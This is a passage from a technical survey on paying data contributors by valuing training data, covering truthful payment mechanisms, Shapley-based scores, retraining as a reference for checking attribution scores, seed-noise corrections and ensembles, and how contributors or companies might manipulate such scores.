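The guarantee is *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, a term from auction theory. It means that, given a client's beliefs about what the others will report, honest reporting maximizes the client's expected value and minimizes the other clients' expected total. Zheng and colleagues prove that an additive value has this property exactly when two conditions hold. Runs that use only part of a client's data must have zero weight in both its total and the others' total. Runs that use all its data must have zero or positive weight in its own total and zero or negative weight in the others' total.

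Leave-one-out values computed over whole clients also meet these conditions. Banzhaf values over whole clients fail them once there are four clients, because a client can lower the others' total value by sabotaging a run that includes it and two others, though this also lowers its own value.

By the uniqueness theorem, Truth-Shapley is the only additive value that distributes the full utility as payments and satisfies the remaining Shapley conditions both among clients and among each client's blocks. The proof applies Shapley's original theorem at each level. Truthfulness is not one of the conditions, so the theorem does not rule out other truthful rules.

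Truthfulness depends on the assumption that each client believes its full, genuine dataset is the best it can offer in every run that calls for all its data. Zheng and colleagues argue that a client who knew of better data would already have used it in the final model. This is convincing for the final model but less so for the smaller ones. A hospital that treats only children may add nothing to the final model by inventing adult patients, since other hospitals supply real ones. But in a run where it trains alone, the invented patients could raise accuracy and therefore its payment. The attacker described earlier did something similar by mixing in synthetic images of classes it lacked. The assumption also excludes clients who want to poison the final model, a case that Zheng and colleagues leave open.

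In the experiments, the attack changed Truth-Shapley payments by 0.0% in every setting. This confirms the algebra but isn't independent evidence, because under the attack a client behaves honestly wherever the weight is zero. When nobody attacked, choosing data by Truth-Shapley gave models about as accurate as choosing by ordinary Shapley. Average scores were 63.8 for Truth-Shapley and 63.7 for ordinary Shapley under one selection rule, and 66.1 and 67.5 under another.

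Truth-Shapley also needs fewer training runs. With three clients of three blocks each, ordinary Shapley over blocks takes 512 runs, one for each subset of blocks, while Truth-Shapley takes 80, or just 8 to compute only the clients' payments. For N clients with at most M blocks each, the number of runs grows roughly as 2^(N+M) for Truth-Shapley, and as 2 to the power of the total number of blocks for ordinary Shapley. With ten clients of ten blocks each, Truth-Shapley would still need about 5.2 million runs for exact block values, but only 1,024 for the payments.

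### A validation set that contributors cannot see

Truth-Shapley makes sure that honest training pays, but it takes the value of the data itself for granted. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, deal with contributors who hand over their data and may have padded, trimmed or corrupted it first. A trusted mediator holds all the submissions and a hidden validation set T. The utility of a group's data is how much it raises the log-probability that a Bayesian model gives to T:

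$$U(S)=\log p(T\mid D_S)-\log p(T).$$

Here D_S is the data submitted by group S. A Bayesian model starts from a prior distribution over its parameters and updates it on the data, so it produces probabilities and not just labels. The log-probability is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

For example, suppose a contributor has data on three patients, all of whom recovered, and the prior treats every recovery rate as equally likely. The model then gives the next patient a 4/5 chance of recovery. If the contributor submits each record three times, the model sees nine recoveries and raises the chance to 10/11. With one hidden patient as the validation set, the contributor expects these values:

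| Hidden patient | Chance, given the true data | Value if honest | Value with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| recovers | 0.8 | 0.470 | 0.598 |
| does not recover | 0.2 | −0.916 | −1.705 |
| average | | 0.193 | 0.137 |

Copying makes the model overconfident, which lowers the expected value. But with only one hidden patient, the copier still earns more than an honest contributor four times out of five. Larger validation sets reduce the role of luck. Scoring by accuracy would not penalise the overconfidence, because the model predicts recovery with or without the copying.

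The scheme needs negative payments. If the payer never charges contributors and rounds negative values up to zero, the copier expects to earn more than the honest contributor (0.478 versus 0.376). Budgets also cause a problem, because the payer has to fix the exchange rate between value and money in advance. Sim and colleagues point out that their proof fails if the rate depends on the submissions. Capping payments also weakens the incentive to report honestly. In one of their tests, honest data and three copies of it both reached the cap and earned the same.

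A contributor's semivalue adds up the utilities of groups that include it and subtracts those of groups that don't. Its data affects only the utilities that count in its favour, and honest data maximises each of these in expectation, so it also maximises the semivalue. The proof needs three assumptions:

- All contributors agree on the model, the prior and how each dataset relates to the quantity the model is estimating.
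- The validation set really does follow the agreed model.
- Each contributor believes that the others' submissions follow it too, as they would if everyone were honest.

Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no contributor expects to gain by being dishonest if all the others are honest. Under the Shapley value, no other equilibrium offers a higher expected total payment. Sim and colleagues give this as a reason to expect contributors to settle on honesty.

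The researchers tested the rule on a synthetic regression problem, heart disease records, power plant readings and images of blood cells, mostly with three contributors. One contributor either reported honestly or used one of five tricks: withholding half its data, adding noise to the labels, adding noise to the inputs, submitting three copies, or adding mislabelled synthetic records. Honesty gave that contributor its highest Shapley value on every dataset. It usually remained the best choice when another contributor mislabelled part of its data. But when the researchers added so much noise to the validation set that the agreed model no longer described that set, withholding or corrupting data sometimes gave the contributor a higher Shapley value than honesty did.

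Computing exact values requires fitting a model for every subset of contributors, which means eight models for three contributors. Each fit can be slow, since the researchers drew thousands of samples from most of their models. The largest model was a small neural network with 100 hidden units. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary neural networks, which are trained by minimising a loss, or to federated learning, where contributors could change their data from one run to the next.

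### Other contributors' data as the test

A payer without a validation set can test on the contributors' own data. Sim and colleagues split each submission at random into a training part and a test part. They pay each contributor the sum of its semivalues on everyone else's test parts, leaving out its own because a contributor could otherwise make its two parts predict each other well. Honest reporting again earned contributors the most on every dataset they tested.

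Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, compare submissions directly and train no model. The name comes from a classical statistical test of whether two samples follow the same distribution. When each record is a single number, the rule works as follows for contributor i:

1. Pool everyone else's data, pick one value t at random and set it aside.
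2. Find the fraction of the remaining pool that is at or below t.
3. Predict that fraction from i's submission and a publicly known prior.
4. Charge i the squared error of the prediction as a loss. A smaller loss means a larger payment.

The mechanism makes the best prediction it can for contributor i, assuming i's submission is genuine. Fake data can only make the prediction worse on average, while more genuine data improves it. An honest contributor with x records, compared with a pool of z records, has an expected loss of at most ¼(1/x + 1/z). Because the loss is always between 0 and 1, the payer can also keep payments positive and within a fixed budget, which is difficult with log-probabilities.

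For text and images, a neural network first turns each record into several hundred numbers, and the rule averages the loss over them. Choosing a prior for such data is hard, so Clinton and colleagues offer a version without one. It replaces the prediction in step 3 with the fraction of i's own data at or below t, optionally after adding some of the other contributors' data to i's. Honesty is then only an approximate equilibrium: lying can reduce the expected loss by at most

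$$\varepsilon=\frac14\left(\frac1x+\frac1z\right),$$

where x now includes any added data. This is a weaker guarantee than it looks. An honest contributor's entire expected loss is also at most ε, and losses can't be negative, so no lie could ever save more than that. As the data grows, ε shrinks, but so does the loss that the payments depend on. A payer who scales the losses up to make the payments worthwhile scales up the possible gain from lying too.

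The experimental evidence is more encouraging. On a dataset of questions about articles, one contributor doubled its submission with sentences written by a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. The contributor's average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011 when it had 500 genuine sentences, and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 when it had 2,500. Adding computer-generated pictures to 1,000 photographs of flowers raised the loss from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Three simpler statistical comparisons also penalised these fakes, so the tests on text and images don't show that the new rule is needed. The difference was clearest in a coin-flip simulation, where each of the simpler comparisons rewarded at least one way of inventing data and the exact version of the new rule rewarded none. Nobody appears to have tested the new rule against a stronger generator, which might contain more information about the subject than the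 public prior does.

The rule also assumes that all contributors draw their data from the same distribution. A hospital's genuine records of a rare disease would differ from the pooled data, so the hospital would incur a larger loss. The rule therefore underpays for unusual data, whereas influence scores tend to overpay for it. Sim and colleagues' method is more flexible because a contributor can tell the mediator in advance that its data is noisier than the others' or differs in some known way.

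### Contributors who collude or ignore payment

These theorems all concern what a contributor expects to earn by acting alone. They don't limit how far a score can move, whereas the safety margin does for errors of a stated size. If A in the Truth-Shapley example sabotages the run on its data alone, so that the utility falls from 0.70 to 0.10, its payment drops from 0.55 to 0.25 and B's rises from 0.35 to 0.65. A loses money, as the theorem implies, but someone who wanted B to rank first might accept the loss. In Sim and colleagues' experiments without a validation set, when one contributor injected mislabelled data, the other contributors' payments fell along with its own, because their scores now depended partly on bad test data.

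False identities and collusion can make dishonesty profitable. If A registers a₁ and a₂ as two separate clients, every client has a single block and Truth-Shapley becomes the ordinary Shapley value over blocks. The attack in the first table then works again and raises A's combined payment from 0.55 to 0.75. Two independent firms that agreed to share their payments could do the same. Sim and colleagues assume that the payer verifies identities, for example through business registrations. This would prevent A from registering as two clients, but it wouldn't prevent two firms from colluding.

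Rules that compare contributors with each other are especially vulnerable to a dishonest majority. Suppose nine of ten contributors submit large datasets from the same invented distribution, whose values are all higher than any genuine value. Under the Cramér-von Mises rule without a prior or added data, the honest contributor's expected loss is about 0.33, while each colluder's is about 0.004.

If the payer scores each dataset on its own against a hidden validation set, which is the semivalue with all its weight on the empty set, nobody else's submission can change a contributor's payment. Sim and colleagues note that reporting honestly is then each contributor's best strategy, whatever the others do. But this rule pays for redundant data in full. In one of their tests, a contributor whose 250 records were all copies of another's scored 0.135, slightly more than the 0.131 of a contributor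 with 300 unique records. The Shapley value reversed the order, giving 0.042 to the contributor with copied records and 0.049 to the one with unique records.

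## Retraining as the reference for checking scores

A payer who uses gradient-based scores avoids the many training runs that semivalues need, but bases payments on predictions. A high influence score for a song predicts that a model trained without the song would behave differently, and the direct way to check this is to train that model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, note that researchers often treat the result as the ground truth for attribution methods. Retraining can serve this purpose because it carries out the change whose effect the scores estimate, without making assumptions about gradients, curvature or whether training has converged.

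### Why one retraining is not enough

If a prediction changes after someone removes an example and retrains, the cause may be the missing example or just the new random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The quantity worth knowing is therefore an average over seeds, the *expected leave-one-out effect*:

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[f(\theta(N,\xi))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[f(\theta(N\setminus\{i\},\xi))\bigr].$$

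Here θ(N, ξ) stands for the parameters that training on the set N produces with random choices ξ, and f is the output of interest.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise in retraining on sets of 150 handwritten digits and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, small enough to remove every example in turn. They trained a small image network from ten random starting points, with and without each example, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested whether removing a given training image changed the loss on a given test image by more than chance. The p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When all runs shared one starting point and only the order of the examples varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487.

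The exact figures deserve little weight. In a well-calibrated test, p-values average about 0.5 when there is no effect, so 0.692 is too high even for pure noise. The test may have been too strict because it did not account for the starting points shared by models trained with and without an example. But the general finding, that noise often obscures the effect of one example, fits later work.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that, on the digits, none of the gradient-based methods they tested gave average scores that correlated with the average effect of retraining. One method, which compares only the directions of two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for retraining. Its scores barely changed from one model to the next but didn't match the effects measured by retraining, so an auditor can't take a score's stability as evidence that it is right.

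### Recovering the effect with many seeds

The 2023 results left open whether the scores were wrong or the reference was too noisy to check them against. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that noise is the main problem. They treat training as a draw from a probability distribution over models, and attribution as predicting how removing data shifts that distribution.

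They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They computed the scores with unrolled differentiation, which follows the derivative of the final parameters through every training step. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was close to zero. It rose as they averaged both over more seeds, approaching 90% with hundreds. The scores did contain the right information, but a check against only a handful of retrainings would have missed it. The test covered only one small network and one test input, though, and unrolled differentiation takes much more computation than an influence function.

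Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *LoRIF*, which presents a method that compresses stored gradients to make influence scores practical for very large models. To validate the method, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 of the passages at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

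Within each seed, all 51 models shared the same starting parameters and batches, except that the batch with the missing passage had seven passages instead of eight. This pairing removes much of the noise, because most of the randomness affects both models in a comparison equally. The average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores larger gradients.

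Those correlations are modest, perhaps partly because of noise that remains after 50 seeds, which Li and colleagues did not correct for. Their 95% intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA, reflect only the choice of 487 test passages. All the test passages share the same 50 removed passages and the same runs, so removing a different 50 could change both correlations by more than the intervals indicate. Checking all 1,024 passages this way would take 51,250 runs.

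### Removing groups

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect, so detecting it takes fewer seeds. The group's effect is also closer to what a payer wants to know about a contributor who supplied thousands of records. But a group's effect can differ greatly from the sum of its members' effects. In the game with three holders, A and B each have a leave-one-out value of zero, yet removing both lowers the utility by 0.6. In the game where three records are worth 0.9 together and nothing otherwise, the three leave-one-out values add up to 2.7.

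*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that accounts for interactions between groups of training data. A datamodel is a function, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how a model would turn out if trained on a given subset of the data. The usual linear version adds up a fixed number for each group in the subset, while this one lets each group's contribution depend on which others are present. On an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups, some redundant and some useful only together, it cut prediction error by 89% compared with the linear version, using observations of 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets.

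They had designed that task to contain strong interactions. The improvement was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, where the share of variance explained rose from 0.579 to 0.668. Once fitted, the function yields approximate Shapley and Banzhaf values without more training runs. An auditor would still have to retrain to settle a dispute over a particular group, since a fitted function can be wrong about subsets nobody has trained on.

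Li and colleagues also tested group removal on the full set of 232,585 Wikipedia passages. For each of ten test passages, they removed the training passages with the highest or lowest scores and retrained the model with three seeds. The table shows the average change in perplexity for groups chosen by LoRIF. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the test passage.

| Passages removed | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring |
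|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The changes have the right sign at every group size, and removing even the top 128 passages, about one in 1,800, has a visible effect. But the larger changes reflect both the missing passages and shorter training. Li and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so a model with a quarter less data also trained for a quarter fewer steps. Keeping the number of steps fixed would have trained the model on each remaining passage more often. Neither choice is obviously correct, and a contract that ties payment to group removal would have to specify one.

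### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions about many random groups:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, usually containing half the examples each.
2. Train R models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs for a test example.
3. Predict the same output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
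4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs across the M subsets, then average it over test examples.

Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and between 5 and 100 seeds for each, which required 500 to 10,000 training runs. Because the LDS averages over seeds, it tests only whether scores predict the mean output. In one of Mlodozeniec and colleagues' examples, removing a data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions much less consistent between runs. They also ranked 20 subsets by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance. The top two subsets in each ranking overlapped by an average of 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST digits, compared with 10% expected from random rankings. So a supplier whose data makes a model erratic could pass a test based only on averages.

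Averaging over a few seeds also leaves noise in the reference itself. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much this lowers the LDS. Let σ_F² be the variance of the expected output from one subset to another, which is the signal, and σ_ε² the variance between seeds on the same subset, which is the noise. Averaging R seeds leaves a noise variance of σ_ε²/R. The noise is unrelated to the scores, so it doesn't change their covariance with the output, but it does increase the output's variance. The measured correlation is therefore

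$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation that noise-free outputs would give. The formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. Vary and colleagues estimated λ on three tasks, and the last three columns show the resulting factor for different numbers of seeds.

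| Task and model | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?), BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With the usual five seeds, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score about 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI. Someone comparing the two scores could wrongly conclude that the method works better on text. Using more subsets doesn't help, since the factor that lowers the scores depends only on λ and R.

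The same ratio is much larger for single examples, which makes them hard to check. The signal behind λ = 3.43 combines the effects of the 25,000 images in a random half of CIFAR-10. If the effects of n examples add up, the variance of the total across random halves is n/4 times the variance of single-example effects. With n = 50,000 and the same noise, λ for single removals is 3.43 × 12,500, or about 43,000. An auditor would need that many seeds per image just to make the noise variance equal to the signal variance, though sharing starting points would reduce the number. For about a thousand records, as in the concrete dataset, n/4 is only about 250, which fits the finding that hundreds of seeds were enough there.

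### Correcting for seed noise

The noise can be measured and subtracted, provided each subset has at least two seeds. The algorithm of Vary and colleagues works as follows for one test example:

1. For each subset, compute the variance of the output between seeds. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate the noise, σ_ε².
2. Average the outputs for each subset, and compute the variance of these averages across subsets.
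3. Subtract σ_ε²/R from that variance. The remainder estimates the signal, σ_F².
4. Divide the covariance between the predictions and the averaged outputs by the standard deviation of the predictions times σ_F.

For example, suppose there are two seeds per subset, the averages have a variance of 2.715, and the noise variance is 3.43. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.715, so the signal variance is 2.715 − 1.715 = 1. A measured correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 × √2.715, or about 0.49. If the estimated signal variance isn't positive, the algorithm returns zero.

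With plain averaging, the best division of N training runs between seeds and subsets gives an error bound that shrinks as N^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs. The correction also improves this rate to N^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes four times as many. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging with 20.

Vary and colleagues also report needing two to five times fewer training runs for a narrower task, reproducing the standard five-seed LDS from only two seeds per subset. They remove the noise from two seeds, then add back the amount that five would have left. The result is comparable with published scores but still understates the method's accuracy. To convert the corrected figures into rank correlations, they assume that scores and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. Across 220 settings, the average discrepancy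 was below 0.006.

Using few subsets introduces another bias. For instance, if the true rank correlation is 0.40, ten subsets give about 0.365 on average under the normal assumption. A formula from 1948 removes this bias, and 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. On CIFAR-10, just four subsets came within about 3% of the result for 300, but only because Vary and colleagues averaged over 2,000 test images and 40 seeds per subset. Four subsets provide almost no information about a single image, so this saving doesn't help a songwriter who disputes the score for one generated track.

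To develop these corrections, they trained 12,000 models on CIFAR-10 and 8,000 on each of the two text tasks, and released the outputs. Other researchers can use the outputs to test a new attribution method without training more models on subsets. A payer who suspects manipulation can't use them to check the scores, because the suspect examples aren't in those datasets.

### What retraining exposes

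Retraining exposes scores that were inflated by exploiting an approximation. For example, an altered image may have an unusually large gradient, which puts its influence score in the top 100, even though a model trained without it makes nearly the same predictions. A payer who retrains without the image, using enough random seeds, will see that it added little value.

The LDS is poor at detecting such cases. Suppose a method scores 10,000 examples perfectly, except that one supplier has inflated the scores of its 100 examples by two standard deviations each. That would move many of them close to the top of the ranking. But if the supplier's true effects are typical, the correlation between predictions and outputs over random halves falls only from 1 to about 0.98, far less than the loss from using five seeds on CIFAR-10. A high LDS therefore shows that a method is accurate overall, but it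 is little evidence that any one supplier's scores are accurate.

A more direct test is to remove all of a supplier's data, retrain with several seeds, and compare the change in accuracy with the sum of the data's scores. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points and the supplier's data adds 0.1 points, 72 runs with the data and 72 without would make the effect three times its standard error. That many runs is practical for a small model and a few disputed suppliers. Shared starting points would reduce the computation needed.

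Retraining does not reveal that an example was altered if the model really depends on it. In the earlier average of ten numbers, nine have a mean of 4 and the tenth is 14, so removing the 14 moves the mean by 1. Suppose its contributor originally had a 6, whose removal would have moved the mean by only 0.2. Submitting a 14 instead makes the number's influence five times as large, and every retraining will confirm that larger influence. Deciding whether the 14 is genuine requires evidence about where it came from, or a payment rule that makes faking it unprofitable.

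A rival can also distort the reference by submitting a copy of someone else's record. The record's leave-one-out value then falls to zero, and retraining with more seeds does not change this. Removing both copies together would show what the record is worth, but an evaluator would do this only if they already suspected that the two were related.

Li and colleagues computed scores for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters but judged repeated retraining infeasible at that size, so they used the tail-patch test instead. This test takes one extra training step on the highest-scoring examples and measures whether the model becomes more likely to produce the output being explained. It is a much weaker defence against manipulation than retraining, because one step on an example moves the parameters along its gradient, and the scores come from the same gradient. An example altered to have a large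 gradient could therefore get a high score and also pass the test. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, gradient-based scores correlated considerably with the effect of one extra training step but failed to match retraining.

### Rerunning a supplier's training

The checks so far rely on the trainer being honest. Yadav and colleagues showed that a company can alter its model to favour one supplier, and an auditor who recomputes the scores from that model will still get the figures the company reported. To catch this, the auditor has to check the training as well as the scores.

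The company can commit to its data, code and settings by publishing a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. It then trains the model with a known random seed. An auditor with access to the files confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training and compares the parameters. The seed should come from a public random draw held after the company publishes the hashes. If the company chose the seed itself, it could train honestly with 100 seeds and deliver the model that most favours its friend, and the auditor's rerun would still match.

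Checking for an exact match takes one training run, but the arithmetic must be repeatable. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences can grow during training. Li and colleagues switched on deterministic algorithms for their 2,550 runs, which is easier to do on one machine than across thousands of processors.

If an exact match is impractical, the auditor can train several models with its own seeds and compare their scores with the company's. Suppose the delivered model gives a named supplier a higher score than any of the auditor's 19 models do. If the delivered model were another honest run, each of the 20 would be equally likely to give the highest score, so this would happen only one time in 20. The same test usually catches a company that does 100 honest runs and delivers the one with the highest score for that supplier, because that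 score would be higher than all 19 of the auditor's about 84% of the time. The auditor has to name the supplier in advance, though, because testing a thousand suppliers would flag about 50 by chance.

Neither check covers data that a contributor altered before the company committed to it, or a slanted evaluation set. Both also require the auditor to see the training data, which a company may be unable or unwilling to share. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by letting the company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. Producing such a proof generally takes far more computation than the work it certifies, and to verify the scores, the proof must cover their calculation as well as the training. For values based on retraining, it would have to cover every run, which means 4,096 proofs of training for the exact Banzhaf values of twelve companies.

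## Averaging scores over several trained models

The random seed affects gradient-based scores as well as retraining. Two models trained on the same data from different starting points will usually give the same example different influence scores. The common remedy is an ensemble: train E models with different seeds, score every example on each model, and use the average,

$$\bar\tau_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\tau_i(\theta_e).$$

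Here τ_i(θ_e) is the score of example i on model e. The method requires E training runs, plus the gradient calculations for each model. Averaging makes scores steadier but does not by itself make them hard to manipulate.

### Noise falls, but a shared shift does not

Suppose each model's score for an example is a fixed value plus random noise with variance σ², and the noise is independent from one model to the next. The variance of the sum is Eσ², and dividing the sum by E divides the variance by E², so the variance of the average is σ²/E. Four models halve the typical error and 100 models reduce it to a tenth. If the models have something in common, such as a starting point, their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of r between any two models, the variance is

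$$\sigma^2\Bigl(r+\frac{1-r}{E}\Bigr),$$

which never falls below rσ², however many models there are.

Suppose a contributor alters the example. If the alteration raises the example's score by δ on one of the E models and has no effect on the others, the average rises by only δ/E. If it raises the score by δ on every model, the average rises by δ, however large E is.

Under a top-k payment rule, averaging can help the attacker. Suppose 10,000 honest examples have true scores with a standard deviation of 1, the random seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, and both follow normal distributions. The payer rewards the top 1%. With one model, the cut-off is about 5.2 because noise pushes some ordinary examples very high. Averaging over 16 models reduces the noise to 0.5 and the cut-off to 2.6. If an attacker raises an ordinary example's score by 3 on every model, its chance of payment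 is 16% with one model and 64% with 16. If the alteration works on only one of the 16 models, the chance is about 1.5%, slightly above the 1% for an honest example.

So the protection depends almost entirely on whether an alteration that works on one model also works on the others.

### What ensembles did for accuracy

Ensembling accounts for much of TRAK's accuracy. In 2023, Park and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.096 with one model and 0.516 with 100 models on cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, they reported 0.271 with 20 models and 0.413 with 100. The experiments' settings differed somewhat, so the number of models may not explain the whole improvement.

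TRAK averages the factor 1 − p, a measure of the models' uncertainty about an example's label, separately from the rest of the formula, and then multiplies the two averages. On the cat and dog photographs, this gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging the products. TRAK also trains each model on a random subset of the data, which Park and colleagues intended to handle duplicated examples better.

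They also looked for ways to train fewer models. One was to use several checkpoints from each run, which are saved states of the model at different points in training. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from 100 separate runs gave an LDS of 0.355, while 100 checkpoints from only five runs gave 0.329. Stopping training early lowered the LDS more. An ensemble of 100 models had an LDS of 0.308 after 25 passes through the data, 0.204 after five and 0.100 after one.

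Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share, such as one in the scoring formula. Influence functions need the inverse Hessian, which researchers usually approximate by treating each layer of the network separately. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, which improves that approximation with a few hundred extra steps for each output of interest. With one model, influence functions computed with ASTRA had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and ensembling often raised it to 0.6. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble reached 0.6, while the usual approximation scored 0.25. Ensembling generally helped more with ASTRA than with the usual approximation, as one would expect if averaging removes noise and leaves shared errors in place.

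Ensembles can be much larger when the model is small. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' 2025 concrete experiment used hundreds of seeds, but few developers could train a language model that many times.

### Dropout and LoRA ensembles

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, propose two substitutes for independent training.

The first uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. Deng and colleagues also apply it after training. Each random mask turns off a tenth of the units in certain layers, which gives a slightly different version of the model. They then average the scores over all the versions. This requires no extra training or stored parameters. In three image-classification settings, TRAK scores averaged over five trained models with dropout masks had a higher LDS than those averaged over 25 independently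 trained models.

The second uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to some of its layers. Deng and colleagues trained a base model for half the usual time, then fine-tuned several sets of these matrices, each on a different random half of the data. They tested this on a transformer with 13 million parameters, trained on 5,000 piano sequences. The table compares the options for that model.

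| Ensemble | Training | Scoring | Parameters stored | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent models | 5 full runs | 5 passes | 65.6 million | baseline |
| One model with D dropout masks | 1 full run | D passes | 13.1 million | can exceed that of 10 independent models |
| One model with three LoRA fine-tunes | 1 half-length run and 3 fine-tunes | 3 cheaper passes | 13.4 million | similar to baseline |

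The LoRA ensemble took 78% less training time and 61% less scoring time than the five independent models. Dropout shifts computation from training to scoring. Five models with 25 masks each need 125 scoring passes, five times as many as 25 independent models. For TRAK, Deng and colleagues found a shortcut that uses the masked models only for the factor 1 − p and takes the gradients from the original models. It roughly halves the dropout ensemble's scoring time at similar accuracy but needs more memory. On MNIST with 25 masks, peak use rose from 342 to 4,787 megabytes.

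Much of dropout's benefit with TRAK has nothing to do with dropout. Each masked pass also draws a new random matrix for compressing the gradients, which averages away some of the compression error. Deng and colleagues separated the two effects on MNIST:

| Method | 1 trained model | 3 trained models | 5 trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass per model | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 25 passes, new random matrices only | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
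| 25 passes, new matrices and dropout | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

New random matrices alone account for half to three fifths of this gain. Dropout also has its own effect, since it helped influence functions, which used no random compression in this test. One model with dropout masks matched ten independently trained models.

All these tests used only 5,000 training examples, and each output in the piano test was a single musical event, such as the start of a note. The LDS reference was 50 models, one for each random subset, so seed noise lowers every figure above, though it should do so by about the same factor. The dattri library has dropout ensembling built in, so trying it on another model takes little work.

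Deng and colleagues measured accuracy and resource use, but did not test the ensembles against an attacker. Dropout versions share one set of parameters, and LoRA versions share most of theirs. An alteration that works on the base model is therefore more likely to work on all of its variants than on independently trained models. New random matrices do not protect against such an alteration, because they compress the same inflated gradients each time.

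### Why averaging is weak against altered data

The attacks on data attribution by Wang and colleagues are the best available evidence on whether alterations carry over between models. Their better-informed attacker in effect optimised against an ensemble from the start. It trained 50 stand-in models on other data of the same kind and altered its images to raise their average score across all 50 models.

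The alterations then worked on a model that was not among the 50. The manipulation gain on CIFAR-10 was 2.17 when the stand-ins were ResNet-18 networks, like the developer's model, and 2.06 when they were the smaller ResNet-9 networks. The attacker had also optimised a simpler score, the plain product of two gradients, while the developer used TRAK. So the alterations worked despite differences in training data, architecture and scoring method. A payer's ensemble usually varies only the seed, which is a smaller difference than any of these. However, ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 are similar, and a mixture of very different architectures might resist manipulation better.

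Shapley values already average over models trained on many subsets, but the better-informed attacker still had a manipulation gain of 2.86 under them. This further evidence is indirect because averaging over subsets isn't the same as averaging gradient scores over seeds.

Wang and colleagues did not test ensembling as a defence, and they describe TRAK in its single-model form. The conclusion that averaging is weak against altered data is therefore inferred from how well the attack transfers. A direct test would run the same attack against ensembles of 1, 10 and 100 models and check whether the manipulation gain falls.

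TRAK's way of building an ensemble could make matters worse. Each model trains on a subset of the data, but Park and colleagues score every example on every model, including those that did not train on it, because this was marginally more accurate. For example, a model might label an altered image correctly with probability p = 0.99 if it trained on the image and p = 0.30 if it did not. If half the models trained on the image, the factor 1 − p averages 0.355. For an ordinary image with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, it averages 0.03. If every model had trained on both images, the factor would be 0.01 for each. These probabilities are invented, but the attack works by making images hard to predict, so a difference in this direction is plausible.

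### A company that chooses which model to score

The case for averaging is stronger when a company trains many models honestly, or saves many checkpoints, and then computes scores from whichever one favours a chosen supplier. But averaging helps only if the company can't choose which models or checkpoints are included.

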